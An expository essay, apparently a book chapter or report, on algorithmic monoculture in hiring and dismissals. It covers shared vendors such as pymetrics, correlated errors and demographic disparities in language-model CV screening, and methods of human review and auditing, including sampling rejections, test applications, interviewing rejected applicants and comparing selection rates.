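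When two firms use the same hiring vendor, the one that hires second is at a disadvantage. It gets the runner-up on the vendor's list because the first firm has already hired the top candidate. With its own recruiter, it would get the highest-ranked remaining candidate from a new list, which wouldn't necessarily repeat the vendor's mistakes.

A small example shows how this can hurt both firms. Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to an employer. A recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the vendor 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of one firm's hire under the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings. In this model, each additional pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by the same factor.

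| This firm uses | The other firm uses its recruiter | The other firm uses the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiter | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| The vendor | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the vendor whatever the other firm does, so both use it and get 6.18 each. They would have got 6.21 each if both had kept their recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the recruiters are, there can be a more accurate vendor that leads to this outcome. The proof needs two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, a firm's first choice must still be better than its second on average. A firm must also do better when its competitor ranks less accurately.

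The loss in the example is only about 0.5%, and it disappears if the vendor ranks the best candidate first 61% of the time instead of 60%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that, for any number of firms, the best possible total value of the hires is at most twice what the firms get when each chooses its source of advice in its own interest.

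The proof compares the actual outcome with the best one in two cases. In the first, firms that hire earlier have already taken people who account for at least half the value of the best outcome, so the actual total is at least half as good. In the second, at least half of that value is still available when the firms' turns come. The firms could have obtained it by switching to the advice they would use in the best outcome, but no firm gains by switching, so they must already be doing at least that well.

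That result assumes that a ranking is more likely to place a better candidate above a worse one than below. The limit weakens as the advice becomes more systematically biased, and disappears if the bias is severe enough. An age cut-off like the one iTutorGroup allegedly used violates the assumption, because it always ranks a good older teacher below a bad younger one. So the result is more reassuring about random mistakes than about the systematic errors that shared software is likely to repeat.

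### Four million applications through one vendor

Until recently there was almost no evidence from real employers that used the same vendor. Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics' records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

For each client, pymetrics built a model by comparing the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role with random profiles from its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1. Applicants who scored above 0.5 were labeled "recommend" and the rest "do not recommend". On average, about 42% of applications were not recommended.

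About 10% of people who applied to four positions were not recommended for any of them. If each application had an independent 42% chance of failing, the figure would be about 3%. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any, while the same rough calculation gives less than 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues use a more careful baseline, calculated from the rejection rates of the positions people actually applied to, and also find significantly more systemic rejection than expected by chance.

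The 4% figure represents only about 21 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions. About 84% of applicants applied to only one. The broader pattern is much better supported, because the excess appears at every number of applications examined.

Companies shared 42 of the models, so a rejection at one company guaranteed a rejection at any other using the same model. This explains part of the excess, but few people applied to two employers with the same model, so most of it must come from separate models that responded similarly to the same game results.

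The excess does not show that the rejections were wrong, because accurate employers acting separately would also tend to reject the same weaker applicants. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether those rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well.

Bommasani and colleagues offer a comparison with an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The rate of rejection from every company closely matched what chance predicts. But the researchers had deliberately made the applicants about equally attractive to employers. With few real differences in quality to agree about, the companies' decisions would look close to independent anyway. The comparison therefore gives only weak support to the idea that the shared vendor caused the excess.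 It is also not a clean contrast between software and people, because Bommasani and colleagues say that some of the 108 companies probably used screening algorithms, although Exame's *Um ‘não’ de uma IA de recrutamento pode te barrar* (2026) describes them as not using AI.

The study's findings on race compare selection rates, so they do not depend on how good the applicants were. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of about 0.90. In US practice, ratios below 0.8 get closer scrutiny. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported a similarly reassuring result from pooled figures.

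Pooling results across positions can hide disparities that point in opposite directions. If a model recommends 40% of Black and 60% of White applicants for one position, and the reverse for another with as many applicants from each group, the combined rates are equal. According to Exame, this happened at pymetrics, whose models recommended fewer Black applicants in some sectors, such as finance, and more in others, such as operational jobs.

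Bommasani and colleagues therefore looked at each position separately. They counted adverse impact where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

| Group | Positions with enough data | With adverse impact | After correction for multiple testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian applicants | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
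| Hispanic applicants | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White applicants | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

Testing hundreds of positions will flag some by chance, so the correction is necessary. It keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to at most 5%, or about four of the 82 flagged for Black applicants. Those 82 are 10.6% of the 772 positions, out of 1,746 in total, that had at least 30 applicants who stated their race and enough data on Black applicants.

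These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the models at the affected positions had recommended every group at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed. The disparities appeared even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it built.

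About 60% of applicants did not state their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the adverse impact, because many affected people are missing and small positions drop out of the analysis. The number of people affected is probably too low, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who stated their race differ from those who didn't.

The study also treats "do not recommend" as a rejection, without data on what employers did next. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research on hiring with fewer applicants, in which recruiters shortlisted people ranked in the bottom half 18% to 31% of the time. At 18%, someone marked "do not recommend" ten times would have an 86% chance of making at least one shortlist. The rate at pymetrics' clients was probably much lower, because their positions received an average of 2,404 applications each. But the recorded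 rate of systemic rejection is an upper estimate of the share of people no employer considered.

The study's own data provide one counterargument to it. The researchers asked pymetrics to score a random sample of people for jobs they had never applied to, and obtained results for 939 people on 495 models. Every person received recommendations from at least 52 models, about 11% of the total.

Apparently, no one in the sample was rejected by every model. But a call-centre job in another country is of little use to an accountant in London, so the researchers limited each person to models that shared other applicants with the models that person had applied to. Under that restriction, a person needed about 25 applications to reduce the chance of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent. Real applicants made an average of 1.24 applications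 through pymetrics, and a recommendation only passed them on to a person who might consider them.

### Whether different language models restore a second chance

Employers that use language models to read CVs could try to avoid this problem by each choosing a different model. To test how much that would help, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models from five companies rate 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants.

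If 20 employers decided independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these people were presumably bad fits for the job, so the gap does not measure wrong rejections. But the models also shared mistakes. On one large set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, almost twice the rate expected from random guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The models in the study date from 2024 or before, and if that relationship still holds, the errors of newer, more accurate models may be even more alike.

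*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) examined where the agreement comes from. The researchers tested ten newer models, each as a base model, trained only to predict text, and as a post-trained model, trained further to follow instructions. Each model saw a vacancy and two realistic profiles and had to choose one person to call back. The researchers varied the name and graduation date on one profile to suggest a different race, sex or age, without changing the qualifications.

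Post-training made the models better at choosing candidates whose skills and background matched the job. It also raised the share of applicants rejected by all ten models from 5.6% to 17.3%. Part of that increase is desirable, since more accurate models should agree more often about weak candidates. But post-trained models were also 3.6% less likely than base models to call back older applicants, and the share of applicants rejected by all ten models ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, mainly because of age.

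The researchers gave every group the same qualifications, so differences in qualifications cannot explain that range. The range is therefore better evidence of harmful shared errors than the overall rise to 17.3%. However, all ten models were small enough to run on a single chip, and commercial hiring products may use larger models or add their own checks.

### Whether monoculture leaves more people without work

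Hedden and Raghavan offer the most thorough defence of monoculture, though Raghavan co-wrote the original argument against it. They point out that if there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will go without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm. Even when firms rank candidates identically, rejection by one doesn't mean rejection by all, because the first firm's choice is no longer available and the runner-up moves to the top of the second firm's list.

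This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture creates unemployment, provided that employers fill all their jobs. Baek and colleagues study the case where some jobs stay empty. If ten firms each have time for one interview and all pick the person with the highest shared score, at most one of them can make a hire, and no one else on the list gets an interview, however good they are. As interview capacity shrinks, the firms' total hires can fall to a tenth of what they would be if the firms interviewed different people.

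Firms can avoid most of this loss by skipping some high scorers, for example by interviewing the top tenth and the third tenth but not the second. To do so, they need to know how many competitors are pursuing each candidate. Baek and colleagues find that a firm would need hundreds of observations to infer that number from its own records, so in practice the vendor would have to provide it.

Even if the number of jobs filled is fixed, monoculture can change who gets them. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) model a market with many firms and applicants, where firms estimate each applicant's true value with some random error. Under monoculture, all firms share one estimate of each applicant, while under polyculture, each firm makes its own.

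With a shared estimate, anyone who scores above the cut-off gets an offer from every firm and can take their favourite job. With separate estimates, a successful applicant may get offers from only a few firms and have to settle for a job they like less. On average, applicants therefore get jobs they like more under monoculture.

Employers are worse off under monoculture. Under polyculture, an applicant needs only one firm to rate them above the cut-off, and strong applicants are the most likely to get such a rating, so with enough firms almost only the best applicants get jobs. Under monoculture, an unlucky estimate counts at every firm, so some strong applicants get no job and weaker ones take their places. Monoculture therefore produces more wrong rejections in this model, even though the same number of people find work and those who do like their jobs more.

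The result for employers depends on how the errors are distributed. Hedden and Raghavan note that if firms occasionally overestimate people wildly, polyculture can be no better than picking at random, because the highest rating mostly reflects luck. Peng and Garg say their results do not address racial or socioeconomic bias that spreads through a shared algorithm. Their model includes bad luck for individual applicants but no consistent disadvantage for any group.

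Kim and colleagues found the same conflict in their simulations with language models. When all employers used one model, applicants who were hired got jobs they ranked higher, but the best-rated candidates were less likely to be hired. Monoculture also reduced the benefit of making more applications. When employers decided randomly and independently, a person who made 30 applications was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who made one. When all employers used the same model, that person was only about twice as likely. This is fairer to people who can't make many applications, but someone the model has misjudged gains less by applying elsewhere.

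Hedden and Raghavan add that separate human recruiters make correlated errors too, such as overrating attractive candidates and underrating those with a foreign accent. They also suggest combining many algorithms into one shared score. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, averaging the separate estimates led to better hires than either ordinary monoculture or polyculture. They concede that this may be impractical, because someone would have to collect all the separate judgements.

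They find it a more persuasive objection that a shared system may learn less. If one algorithm stops choosing a type of candidate after a few bad results, another may still try such candidates and find that they do well. In simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, polyculture made better hires than ordinary monoculture and left society better informed about who the best candidates were. The simulations assume that every firm sees how every other firm's hires perform. Real employers do not, so an outside observer would need all their records to gain the full benefit.

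However, a shared system could make a fault easier to find. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination may be easier to detect when outcomes depend on one algorithm's ranking than when they result from many. The formula for harm before discovery supports this if a fault found by one employer is fixed for all. Suppose q is 0.1% and ten employers each have their own software with its own fault. They will make about 10,000 wrong decisions in total before finding all ten faults. If they instead share one faulty tool, and the first employer to find the fault tells the vendor, who corrects it for everyone, the total is about 1,000. If each employer has to find the fault itself and changes only its own settings, the total is again about 10,000.

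The vendor is best placed to combine the evidence, but it also has to analyse each position separately. pymetrics held the records of all 156 employers, but its researchers missed the disparities because they analysed the applications for all positions together.

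## Human review before a decision takes effect

A vendor can see a disparity in its records only after its software has scored many people, but a reviewer can catch a wrong decision before it takes effect. This protects the person even if nobody ever finds the underlying fault. Each error caught is also evidence of a possible fault, so a recruiter who reverses the same kind of rejection three times in a week has reason to check the software.

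### What a reviewer needs to catch an error

Suppose attendance software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker for missing three shifts, but she had approved leave for all three. The manager who must approve the dismissal needs evidence the software did not use, such as her leave record, as well as time to read it and the authority to stop the dismissal. He also needs to form his own view of the absences, because a manager who starts from the software's conclusion may look only for reasons to agree with it.

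A review can fail if just one of these conditions is missing. Human resources staff at Amazon had evidence of the false no-shows but little power to fix the cause. Hospital reviewers had the original transcripts but were using the software to save time. Michigan's fraud findings were wrong 44% of the time even when staff had some part in them.

A reviewer can check a leave record to find out whether an absence was authorised, but has to predict from an application whether someone would do a job well. To test how well recruiters make such predictions, Lerner and Bergman, in *Are recruiters better than a coin flip at judging resumes?*, asked 76 technical recruiters to judge about 30 engineers' CVs each and paid them extra for accuracy. The engineers had all taken mock technical interviews on interviewing.io, a practice platform that Lerner runs, so the researchers knew who had passed.

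The recruiters' choices matched the result of the engineer's first mock interview 55% of the time. Candidates they gave a 0–5% chance of passing did pass 47% of the time, and those they gave a 95–100% chance passed 64% of the time. Two recruiters who read the same CV agreed on whether to interview the person 64% of the time. Recruiters said yes to 62% of CVs overall, so two of them would have agreed about 53% of the time by chance.

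One mock interview is a noisy measure of skill, so even an excellent judge of engineers would have scored well below 100%. The platform also benefits commercially if employers believe that CVs are misleading. But two simple models, which used little besides years of experience, well-known employers and universities, race and gender, predicted the results of the same interviews more accurately than the recruiters did, so noise in the interviews can't fully explain the recruiters' errors.

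### What it costs to read the rejections

Bommasani and colleagues write that people cannot feasibly review every application by hand when a position receives 2,404, the average at pymetrics' clients. An employer could instead read only the applications that pymetrics did not recommend, which were 41.8% of the total, or about 1,005 per position. The table uses reading times for CVs, but pymetrics scored games, so the table illustrates the scale of the task and not what pymetrics' clients would have spent.

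| Time per application | Rejections only (1,005) | All applications (2,404) |
|---|---|---|
| 31 seconds | 8.7 hours | 21 hours |
| 44 seconds | 12 hours | 29 hours |
| 1 minute 40 seconds | 28 hours | 67 hours |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 401 hours |

The recruiters Lerner and Bergman studied spent a median of 31 seconds on a CV. At that speed, one person could review all the rejections for a position in little more than a working day. The recruiters spent longer on the CVs they rejected, a median of 44 seconds. In an experiment about ten years earlier, Lerner found a median of 1 minute 40 seconds.

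In 31 seconds, a reviewer reading at an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute can get through about 130 words, a fraction of most CVs. That leaves no time to compare the candidate's experience with the job's requirements or open a second document. The recruiters in the experiment seem to have looked mainly for familiar names. They were 35% more likely to pick candidates who had worked at a top technology company.

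Suppose 100 of the 1,005 rejections are wrong, and the reviewer judges both suitable and unsuitable applicants correctly 55% of the time. She reinstates 55 of the suitable applicants, but also about 407 of the unsuitable ones. Only 12% of the people she reinstates are suitable, compared with 10% of everyone rejected, so her review is only slightly better than reinstating 462 people at random.

In ten minutes, a reviewer could read a candidate's CV and answers against the job's requirements and write down a reason. At that rate, reviewing the roughly 1,000 rejections for one position would take one person 167 hours, or just over four working weeks. Pymetrics' average client had about 11 positions in records covering four years, so reviewing all its rejections would have taken nearly 1,900 hours, or roughly one person's working year spread over four years. "Not feasible" therefore seems too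 strong for the average client, although the largest would have needed many more hours, and applications tend to arrive in bursts.

It is less clear that the extra time would improve the decisions. Lerner and Bergman found that judgements taking more than 45 seconds were more accurate, but the recruiters chose how long to spend, and the CVs they spent longer on may have been easier to judge. Lerner concluded from an earlier experiment that time did not matter. Neither experiment compared a skim with a ten-minute review.

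Dismissals are fewer, and the evidence about them is usually better. If a warehouse proposes 40 dismissals a month for absence and it takes 15 minutes to check each one against the leave records, the checks take ten hours a month and give definite answers.

### When managers overrule a useful test

A reviewer with authority can also use it badly. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service work similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating, but they also had interviews and CVs and could still hire whomever they preferred.

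Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer than comparable workers hired without it. This mattered to the firms because the median worker left after 99 days, having spent several weeks in paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues then counted exceptions, meaning cases where a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or hired a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. On average, the managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation above average, the people they hired stayed for 6–7% less time, or about a week less for the median worker.

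A reviewer who accepts an applicant despite a low score is making an exception of this kind. The managers who made more exceptions had worse hires. They should have had better ones if managers had mostly used their interviews to spot good people whom the test had underrated.

Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. However, the result held in hiring rounds with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this was less likely to happen. They also looked at applicants whom a manager passed over at first but hired in a later month. Green applicants who had lost out to a red applicant stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. Those who had lost out to a yellow applicant stayed 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance.

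Length of stay is only one measure of a good hire. The researchers also had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the workers, and they found no clear relationship between exceptions and output. They warn that managers' impressions may be more useful in complex jobs, and that strict limits on exceptions would also constrain managers who have good information.

This is good evidence against letting reviewers overrule a sound test whenever they disagree with it. It is much less informative about reviewers who correct factual errors, for example by restoring an applicant whose licence the software failed to read. An employer could let a reviewer reverse any decision that rests on a wrong record, but require a second opinion when the reviewer merely disagrees with a prediction. Neither study tested this rule, but it would also have suited Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who replaced right advice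 more often than they corrected wrong advice.

### Getting reviewers to look

In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues tested ways to make people check an AI system's recommendations. Participants selected applicants using a dashboard that showed the applicants' data in either a highly condensed or a more detailed form. Beforehand, some read general information about the system, some read a warning that it could make errors, and some read that they were responsible for the decision.

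Participants who had read the warning about errors checked more and rated their own decisions more highly, but those reminded of their responsibility did not, which the researchers had not expected. An employer that asks managers to tick a box accepting responsibility for each rejection may therefore get little extra checking. A statement of how the software fails, such as "it often misses foreign qualifications", would probably help more, because it also gives the reviewer something to look for.

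People who were shown condensed data spent less time on the screen that displayed it. A reviewer who sees only a red mark also has nothing to check it against. Kupfer and colleagues recommend showing less aggregated data.

Participants who checked more also selected more suitable applicants. But conscientious people may both check more and choose better, so pushing a careless reviewer to check might help less than this correlation suggests. The experiment also does not show whether a warning still works after a reviewer has seen no errors for months.

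The results for warnings were less encouraging in a larger experiment. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a test of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. It was carried out for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. Each participant made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money. Participants earned more if the person they chose had done well.

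About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received them from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The warned participants followed the generic model as much as the others followed the fair one. Participants who decided alone somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model. The fair model did not remove the bias based on nationality.

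Even when the model graded one applicant two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But the model's bias still influenced participants enough to reverse their own preference, so an employer can't assume that reviewers who often overrule a biased tool are correcting its bias.

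EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That is a fair conclusion about the kind of oversight tested, but participants had very little information for checking the recommendations. They saw the same six facts as the generic model, none of which could show that a recommendation was wrong, and their pay depended on the applicants' performance, not on fairness. In another experiment, by Wilson and colleagues, participants who first took a test of unconscious bias were up to 13% more likely to pick candidates who did not fit the racial stereotype for the job.

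Gaudeul and colleagues also held interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals. The participants asked for guidance on when to overrule a recommendation and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out to be right. They also said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A reviewer who thinks her employer wants the cheapest or fastest outcome might not use her formal authority.

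### Choosing which cases a person sees

Reviewers who have to check all 2,404 applications are tempted to skim, so they may miss errors even though the employer has every case reviewed. They also spend more than half of their time on applicants the software has passed.

Reviewing only the adverse decisions focuses reviewers' time on mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed. But the reviewer then knows that the software rejected every applicant in her pile, and she may read only to confirm the rejections. To guard against this, the employer can hide the scores and mix in some applications that the software passed. Adding one for every four rejections means about 250 more files per position, or about 42 hours of review at ten minutes each. The added files also help the employer check whether the reviewer is reading, since a reviewer who rejects every strong applicant among them is probably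 not.

An employer can reduce the number of applications people have to review by referring only the uncertain cases to them. With a pass mark of 0.5, like pymetrics', the employer could pass everyone who scores above 0.6, reject everyone below 0.4 and have a recruiter read the applications in between.

Reviewing only the rejections just under the pass mark works well for random errors, which tend to cluster there because even a small misjudgement changes the outcome. Suppose the software would reject 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 200 of the 1,000 scored just under the mark. Those 200 might include 60 of the wrong rejections. The recruiter could then find more than half of the errors in a fifth of the time it would take to review all 1,000.

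Reviewing only uncertain cases can miss systematic errors, because a model can be confidently wrong. Its score reflects how closely a case matches the patterns it has learned, and it can't separately check whether those patterns or the data are correct. Suppose the software can't read a certain foreign diploma and records "no qualification" for 30 well-qualified applicants. The model can't distinguish them from people without a qualification, so it scores them all at 0.05 and the recruiter never sees them. Fixed rules produce no uncertain cases to review. For example, the age limit that iTutorGroup allegedly used would automatically reject a 61-year-old man.

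The employer never sees how low-scoring people would have performed, so it would also be leaving the software's decisions unreviewed where it has the least evidence that they are right.

Uncertainty can also mean two things. A score of 0.5 may mean that the training data include many similar people, half of whom succeeded. A score of 0.2 may be little more than a guess, because the data include only three people like the applicant. A rule that refers scores near the pass mark to a human reviewer would miss the second applicant. Li and colleagues' exploring model measured the second kind of uncertainty, and an employer could use the same measure to decide whom to refer. That measure still would not help the 30 applicants with the unreadable diploma, because the model has plenty of data on people without qualifications.

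The recruiter can get some protection by also reviewing a random sample of the rejections that were not close to the cutoff. If she reads 40 of these 800, there is about a 79% chance that the sample includes at least one of the 30 applicants. She still needs to see the original diploma to notice the mistake.

Asking reviewers to flag their own doubtful cases would have a similar problem. In Lerner and Bergman's study, the candidates recruiters were most pessimistic about still passed almost half the time.

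### Judging before seeing the score

A recruiter can keep the software's score from influencing her by reading the application against written criteria and recording a decision and a reason before she looks at the score. Her decision stands if it is consistent with the score. Otherwise, a second person reads the file, or someone looks for evidence that could settle the question. This also prevents her from clicking through decisions in bulk, because she has to open each file to record a decision and a reason. The process takes as long as a full review, plus the time spent on disagreements.

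A recruiter could disagree with many of the software's rejections. Lerner and Bergman's recruiters wanted to interview 62% of the candidates. At that rate, a recruiter whose judgements were unrelated to the software's would disagree with about 620 of the 1,005 rejections. The employer would learn little from most of these disagreements about which of the two was right. The method suits questions that have a definite answer, such as whether an absence was authorised, because disagreements should be rare and somebody can resolve them.

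There is little direct evidence from hiring. Kupfer and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Langer and colleagues, which found that the timing of a system's support can affect how satisfied people are with their selection decisions and how capable they feel. Satisfaction and feeling capable are not measures of whether the decisions are right.

The best field data concern the opposite order, in which recruiters see the software's suggestions first. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 recruiting jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, a recruiter searches a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contacts around 20 people. Since 2023 the system has first offered a list of 100 recommended candidates, which the recruiter can browse or skip. The search results don't show names, photos or gender.

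Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance by dividing a woman's chance of selection by a man's, so that 1 means equal chances.

| How the candidates were selected | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations, with no recruiter | 0.70 |
| Recruiter skipped the list and searched | 0.81 |
| Recruiter looked at the list, then searched | 0.85 |
| – candidates picked from the list | 0.79 |
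| – candidates found in the later search | 0.88 |

Recruiters who looked at the list partly corrected its imbalance when they picked from it, and their own searches afterwards were the most balanced of all. Unlike approving a list, searching can turn up people the software left out.

Looking at the list may not have caused the improvement. Recruiters chose whether to use it for each job, often based on the industry or how difficult the job seemed. The jobs also differed before any recruiter acted. The AI's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71 in jobs where recruiters looked at the list, compared with 0.68 in jobs where they skipped it, according to a rough calculation from the published averages. Recruiters who used the list did 0.04 better overall than those who skipped it, so differences between the jobs could explain most of the gap.

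A gender-balanced list can still leave out the best candidates of both sexes, and Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired. It does know which candidates responded positively when contacted. Positive responses had almost no relationship with gender balance, so candidates on the more balanced lists do not seem to have been less interested.

### Using a second model as the reviewer

A second AI model can read all 1,005 rejections within minutes and without fatigue, but it is a useful check only if it tends to be right where the first model is wrong.

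Kim and colleagues found that language models share mistakes, which gives reason to doubt that it would be. In their largest sample, 349 models answering multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random.

They also tested what happens when one model marks another's answers. The marking model overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong when it was mistaken. In several cases, its scores were especially inflated for models from its own company.

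An applicant is either accepted or rejected, so two models that are both wrong about an applicant always agree. A second model's value as a reviewer therefore depends on how often it is wrong about the same people as the first. Kim and colleagues compared models' CV ratings with a human's, which gives a rough idea of this overlap. The errors of two typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

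Suppose each model wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applicants. If their errors were independent, the second model would confirm 10 of every 100 wrong rejections by the first and catch the other 90. If the errors followed a normal curve and had a correlation of 0.65, it would confirm about 43 and catch about 57. The second model would still be worth its low price, but an employer that assumed independence would expect it to catch more errors than it does. The true correlation may be lower than 0.65, because any error in the human ratings made all the models appear wrong in the same direction.

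This calculation covers only errors of judgement. If both models receive a record that falsely lists three unauthorised absences, the second will recommend dismissal as readily as the first, whichever company made it. The reviewing software has to consult a different source. For absences, it needs only a simple rule to block any dismissal that counts a day of approved leave as an unauthorised absence, and to send the case to a manager.

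## Audits and tests of a running system

An employer that can't have someone read every rejection can still test the software while it runs. Staff can read a sample of rejections, submit test applications for which they already know the correct decision, interview a few people the software rejected, or compare how often different groups get through. These checks make a fault more likely to be found sooner, so it harms fewer people, but they don't help an applicant whose file nobody picks.

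### Reading a random sample of rejections

Suppose a system rejects 2,000 applicants a month, 3% of them wrongly, and a recruiter reads 50 of the rejections, chosen at random. Each one has a 97% chance of being right. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.97 to the power of 50, or 22%, so she has a 78% chance of reading at least one wrong rejection. Reading all 50 takes her about eight hours at ten minutes each.

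| Share of rejections that are wrong | Chance of noticing at least one in 50 files | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, and she recognises every error she reads | 78% | 1.3 months |
| 3%, and she misses half of them | 53% | 1.9 months |
| 0.1%, and she recognises every error she reads | 4.9% | about 20 months |

Even if she misses half the errors, the software wrongly rejects about 113 people on average before she notices one. Without sampling, and with a 0.1% chance of discovering each error, the average is 1,000. The real benefit is smaller than this difference because, after noticing an error, she still has to work out why the software made it.

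Rare errors are harder to find. At an error rate of 0.1%, two of the month's 2,000 rejections are wrong, and about 40 wrong rejections build up before the recruiter is likely to come across one. But rare errors often affect one type of case. Suppose 20 of the rejected applicants have a foreign diploma, and the software misread two of those diplomas. If the recruiter reads ten of these 20 files, she has a 76% chance of finding at least one of the errors.

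Employers therefore also need to sample by group and by type of case, for example people with career breaks, scanned documents or recent medical leave. They can target only the types they have thought of, so part of the sample should still come from all rejections.

Finding no errors in a random sample of 50 rejections doesn't rule out a high error rate. If 6% of rejections were wrong, such a sample would still have almost a 5% chance of containing no errors, and the system would be wrongly rejecting about 120 people a month.

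Recruiters are poor at judging suitability from a CV, so they should mainly check whether the software read the documents correctly and applied the stated criteria.

### Applications with known answers

A woman exposed iTutorGroup's alleged age limit by sending the same application twice with different birth dates. An employer can test its own software this way at any time. It might submit an application that plainly meets every requirement, then resubmit it after changing one detail that shouldn't matter, such as the country of the degree or a year of parental leave.

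Running each application once is enough if the software always gives the same result for the same input. A language model may give different results each time. If it wrongly rejects a certain application 10% of the time, a single run will probably miss the error, while 20 runs have an 88% chance of catching it at least once.

Testing a running system can reveal failures that comparisons between groups miss. For example, software that gives every applicant 70 out of 100 treats all groups equally but can't help an employer decide whom to hire. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) tested eight widely used AI platforms on CVs. One experiment used matched fictitious CVs to look for racial and gender bias. The other checked whether the platforms noticed when a CV didn't suit the job or its keywords had been manipulated. Several platforms that seemed relatively unbiased couldn't tell relevant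 experience from irrelevant experience.

Webster also describes an audit by Rhea and colleagues of two commercial tools that predict personality, Humantic AI and Crystal. The tools' results changed substantially with details irrelevant to the job, such as the file format of the CV. An auditor can find errors this way without knowing the applicant's true personality, because if the same CV gets different results as a PDF and as a text file, at least one result is wrong.

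The main weakness of test applications is that somebody has to think of an error before they can test for it. Invented files also tend to be tidier than real ones, so a test set of clean PDFs wouldn't have revealed the misread scans in Thalamus Cortex. There is also no known right answer to test against when an applicant is borderline.

Testing one program at a time can also miss faults in the hand-off between programs. Amazon could have found the fault behind its false no-shows by creating a fictitious employee, approving her leave, leaving her absent for a week and checking whether the attendance software began to dismiss her.

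### Interviewing people the software rejected

Sampling and test applications can show that the software misread a file, but not whether it rejects people who would have done well, because the employer never sees rejected applicants at work. An employer can learn some of this by reserving some interview places for people with low scores.

In the earlier example, 100 of the 850 rejected applicants in the first pool were suitable, as were 300 of the 850 in the second. If the employer had interviewed 40 randomly chosen rejected applicants from each pool, it would have found about five suitable people in the first and about 14 in the second.

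Forty interviews give only a rough estimate. If 14 of the 40 people turn out to be suitable, the true share is probably between 22% and 50%, so the employer turned away between about 190 and 430 suitable people. That range is still much narrower than the range of 0 to 850 that was consistent with the employer's records alone.

The low scorers who get the reserved places have to be chosen at random. If a manager picks the most promising ones, the employer learns little about the others. The interviewers shouldn't know who came in through a reserved place, because they may mark those people down. Ideally, the reserved places are added to the usual number of interviews, so that nobody with a higher score loses one.

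Interviewers who share the software's bias against career breaks will confirm its rejections. An employer can learn how the rejected applicants perform in the job only by hiring some of them.

Employers could use the same idea for dismissals that rest on a prediction. If software predicts that 50 workers will perform badly next year, the employer could keep ten of them, chosen at random, and see whether they do.

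### Comparing selection rates

An employer can compare how often the software selects people from different groups every month, for everyone who applied, because the comparison requires no data on how anyone performed. If a tool passes 50% of men and 38% of women, the impact ratio is 38 divided by 50, or 0.76, below the usual US threshold of 0.8.

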